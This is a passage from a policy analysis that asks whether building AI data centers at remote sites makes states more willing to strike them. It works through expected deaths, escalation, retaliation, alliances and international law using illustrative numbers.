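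Remote siting may make threats against AI data centers more usable, because a state could carry them out without killing many people. This is mainly an inference from other evidence, such as Delaney's advice on siting and Lin-Greenberg's survey of officers about unmanned aircraft. Neither source measures how often states would bomb a data center in a desert compared with one in a suburb, so the size of the effect is unknown.

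A more usable threat could even lead to fewer strikes, if the owner takes it seriously and stops. The chance of a strike is

chance that the owner crosses the rival's line × chance that the rival then strikes

Suppose that when a data center campus is beside a town, its owner has a 50% chance of crossing the rival's red line, and the rival has a 10% chance of striking if that happens. The chance of a strike is then 5%. Moving the campus to a remote site raises the rival's chance of striking after a crossing to 25%. If the owner responds by cutting its chance of crossing the line to 20%, the chance of a strike is still 5%. If the owner's chance of crossing stays at 50%, the chance of a strike rises to 12.5%.

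Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a state would not race for superintelligence at all costs if it expected a strong response. MIRI doubts that the prospect of a delay would deter a government that thinks it is competing for survival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM can work only if the key people already believe in it. If a president has never thought of a training run as a provocation, putting the data center in a desert makes it easier to bomb without making the president more careful. The paper also predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving, whereas a campus will probably stand in the same place for decades.

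### Deaths from the strike and deaths from what follows

If the strike itself were the only danger, moving the campus to a remote site would be safer unless the move made a strike more than 40 times as likely. Expected direct deaths are the chance of a strike multiplied by the deaths it would cause, and the move cuts those deaths from 200 to 5, a factor of 40. If the chance of a strike beside the town is 1%, the chance at the remote site would have to exceed 40% for the move to increase expected direct deaths.

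A strike can also kill people elsewhere, through retaliation, a wider war or the loss of services. If F is the number of these deaths to expect after each strike, and F is the same at both sites, the move lowers total deaths unless the chance of a strike rises by more than

(200 + F) / (5 + F)

| Deaths expected from what follows (F) | Rise in the chance of a strike that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
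| 0 | 40 times |
| 10 | 14 times |
| 100 | 2.9 times |
| 1,000 | 1.2 times |
| 10,000 | 1.02 times |

With F at 1,000, the limit is 1,200/1,005, or about 1.2. If the chance beside the town is 10%, the move increases expected deaths once the chance at the remote site exceeds 11.9%. All of these inputs are invented. The table shows how quickly the case for remote siting weakens as F grows, but nobody knows the true value of F.

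A strike between great powers could fall far past the last row of the table. If it had a 1% chance of leading to a war that killed 10 million people, F would be 100,000, and a 0.2% rise in the chance of a strike would cancel out the lives saved at the site.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is determined, with a D* above 200. By the same calculation, if F is 1,000, moving the campus increases expected deaths when the chance that the rival is hesitant, with a D* between 5 and 200, is more than about 2%.

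Between great powers, even a tiny increase in the chance of a strike can cancel the lives saved by moving a data center to a remote site. B and R are both so large that D* is unlikely to fall between 5 and 200. Suppose D* is equally likely to be anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000. The chance that it falls between 5 and 200 is then about one in a thousand, and the move raises the chance of a strike from 49.9% to almost exactly 50%, a relative increase of about 0.2%. If F is 100,000, the extra risk of war cancels nearly all the lives saved.

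The calculation so far assumes that F is the same at both sites, but F would be lower at the remote one if Delaney is right about escalation. If the move cuts F from 1,000 to 500, the limit rises from 1.2 to about 2.4 (1,200/505). If the move doubles the chance of a strike, it still saves lives as long as F at the remote site is below 595.

How much restraint remains therefore depends largely on how much the victim's response varies with the number of dead. In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, the response depended heavily on whether anyone had died, but the teams had lost only one aircraft. A government that had lost its lead in AI might respond as fiercely to 5 deaths as to 200.

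### Restraints that don't depend on the neighbours

Fear of retaliation can do the work that nearby civilians did. Moving the campus removes 195 expected deaths from the attacker's side of the sum. If the owner's government makes the attacker expect a response that costs 195 more, every attacker's D* falls by 195, and exactly the same attackers strike as before:

D* − 195 > 5 is the same condition as D* > 200

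The hesitant attacker stays away again, and the determined one kills 5 people instead of 200. In general, the extra threat has to be worth λ(D_old − D_new), so it can be smaller against an attacker who cares little about civilians. But a government that makes such a threat may have to carry it out, which adds to F.

The United States has not clearly said how it would respond to an attack on its AI data centers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks a national AI deterrence strategy tenth in importance and says it would fill "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". It recommends a detailed, mostly secret policy for officials and a shorter, less specific public statement for rivals. Its example responses are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which would probably not deter a state willing to fire missiles at American soil. Wildeford and Delaney describe a tougher option, a commitment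 to massive retaliation, but call it risky. Such a commitment would also undermine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on rivals believing they can get away with sabotage.

Economic ties are also part of R, and they restrain an attacker equally wherever the building stands. There seems to be little analysis of how much they would matter here. They did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, although Germany alone bought more than half of its gas imports from Russia. Ties are more likely to protect a particular site if the attacker's own companies are nearby. In Johor, in southern Malaysia, American and Chinese firms are investing heavily in data centers, so a Chinese strike there could damage Chinese property. The Modern War Institute finds it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly and expects diplomatic pressure instead.

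The target's allies could strengthen or weaken an attacker's restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a country handed its AI research over to AI systems, even its allies would be gravely concerned, because they would also suffer if humans lost control of the result. Those allies might then condemn an attack only mildly. But RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and many governments would probably agree. If a remote data center is on an ally's territory, the alliance deters attack more than the risk of civilian deaths does. Norway, Sweden and Finland all belong to NATO, so Russia would have to consider how the other members would respond to an open strike on a data center there, even one in an empty forest.

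Remote siting weakens only some of the legal objections to a strike. Under the laws of war, an attacker must show that the target is a military objective. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that a data center can become one if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action. That test does not depend on location, and it is easy to meet if the armed forces rent space on the servers. In The Intercept (2026), the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz said that under the dominant legal view the entire building can then qualify. The attacker must also avoid excessive harm to civilians, and a desert site largely removes this objection. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls Iran's attacks on data centers likely war crimes, and its wider concern is how far military and civilian computing have become intertwined. A remote campus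 that served only the military would escape most of that criticism.

In peacetime a strike would also break the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force, unless the attacker could claim self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a basis for that claim by arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war. The penalties for breaking the ban may be light. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned it unanimously and the United States briefly held back a delivery of fighter jets. A leader who thought the country's survival was at stake would readily accept such penalties.

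Once a data center is remote, the only people near the blast are the workers on site. Five workers would restrain only an attacker whose D* is 5 or less. A campus under construction is better protected by day, when as many as 400 deaths are expected. That would stop the hesitant attacker, but only until night, when expected deaths fall to about 40 and the attacker would go ahead.

An attacker may also give less weight to the deaths of staff than to those of passers-by. Delaney's list of possible actions includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, and an attacker prepared to do that would count a researcher's death as a gain. Israel deliberately killed nuclear scientists in Iran in June 2025. But the people on duty at a remote campus are mostly technicians and guards. The researchers work in or near big cities, even when the chips are in a desert.

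Even very large indirect harm can fail to restrain attackers, because they seldom predict it. An attack on a remote campus may also cause little indirect harm. Brookings notes that companies have reason to put the computers that answer users' questions close to those users, which would leave mostly training at remote sites. A proposed campus in rural Utah would have its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station. An attack would cause more indirect harm if much of the economy depended on the campus. The Modern War Institute thinks a few dozen huge sites could become that important, and a rival might then expect an attack to damage its own trade.

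Another way to replace the lost restraint is to make the strike less useful. If the hesitant attacker's chance of success falls from 50% to 35% because the owner can resume training at other sites, its D* drops from 50 to −10 and it leaves the remote campus alone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the whole AI industry more resilient for a similar reason. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint. Patell and Guest suggest ways for the United States to reassure rivals, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI models. Reassurance would lower B, though Delaney doubts that any promise would still bind a country once it had overwhelming power. Hendrycks and colleagues would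 object to resilience more strongly than to reassurance, because a rival would lose its leverage over the owner if the campus were both far from any town and not worth bombing.
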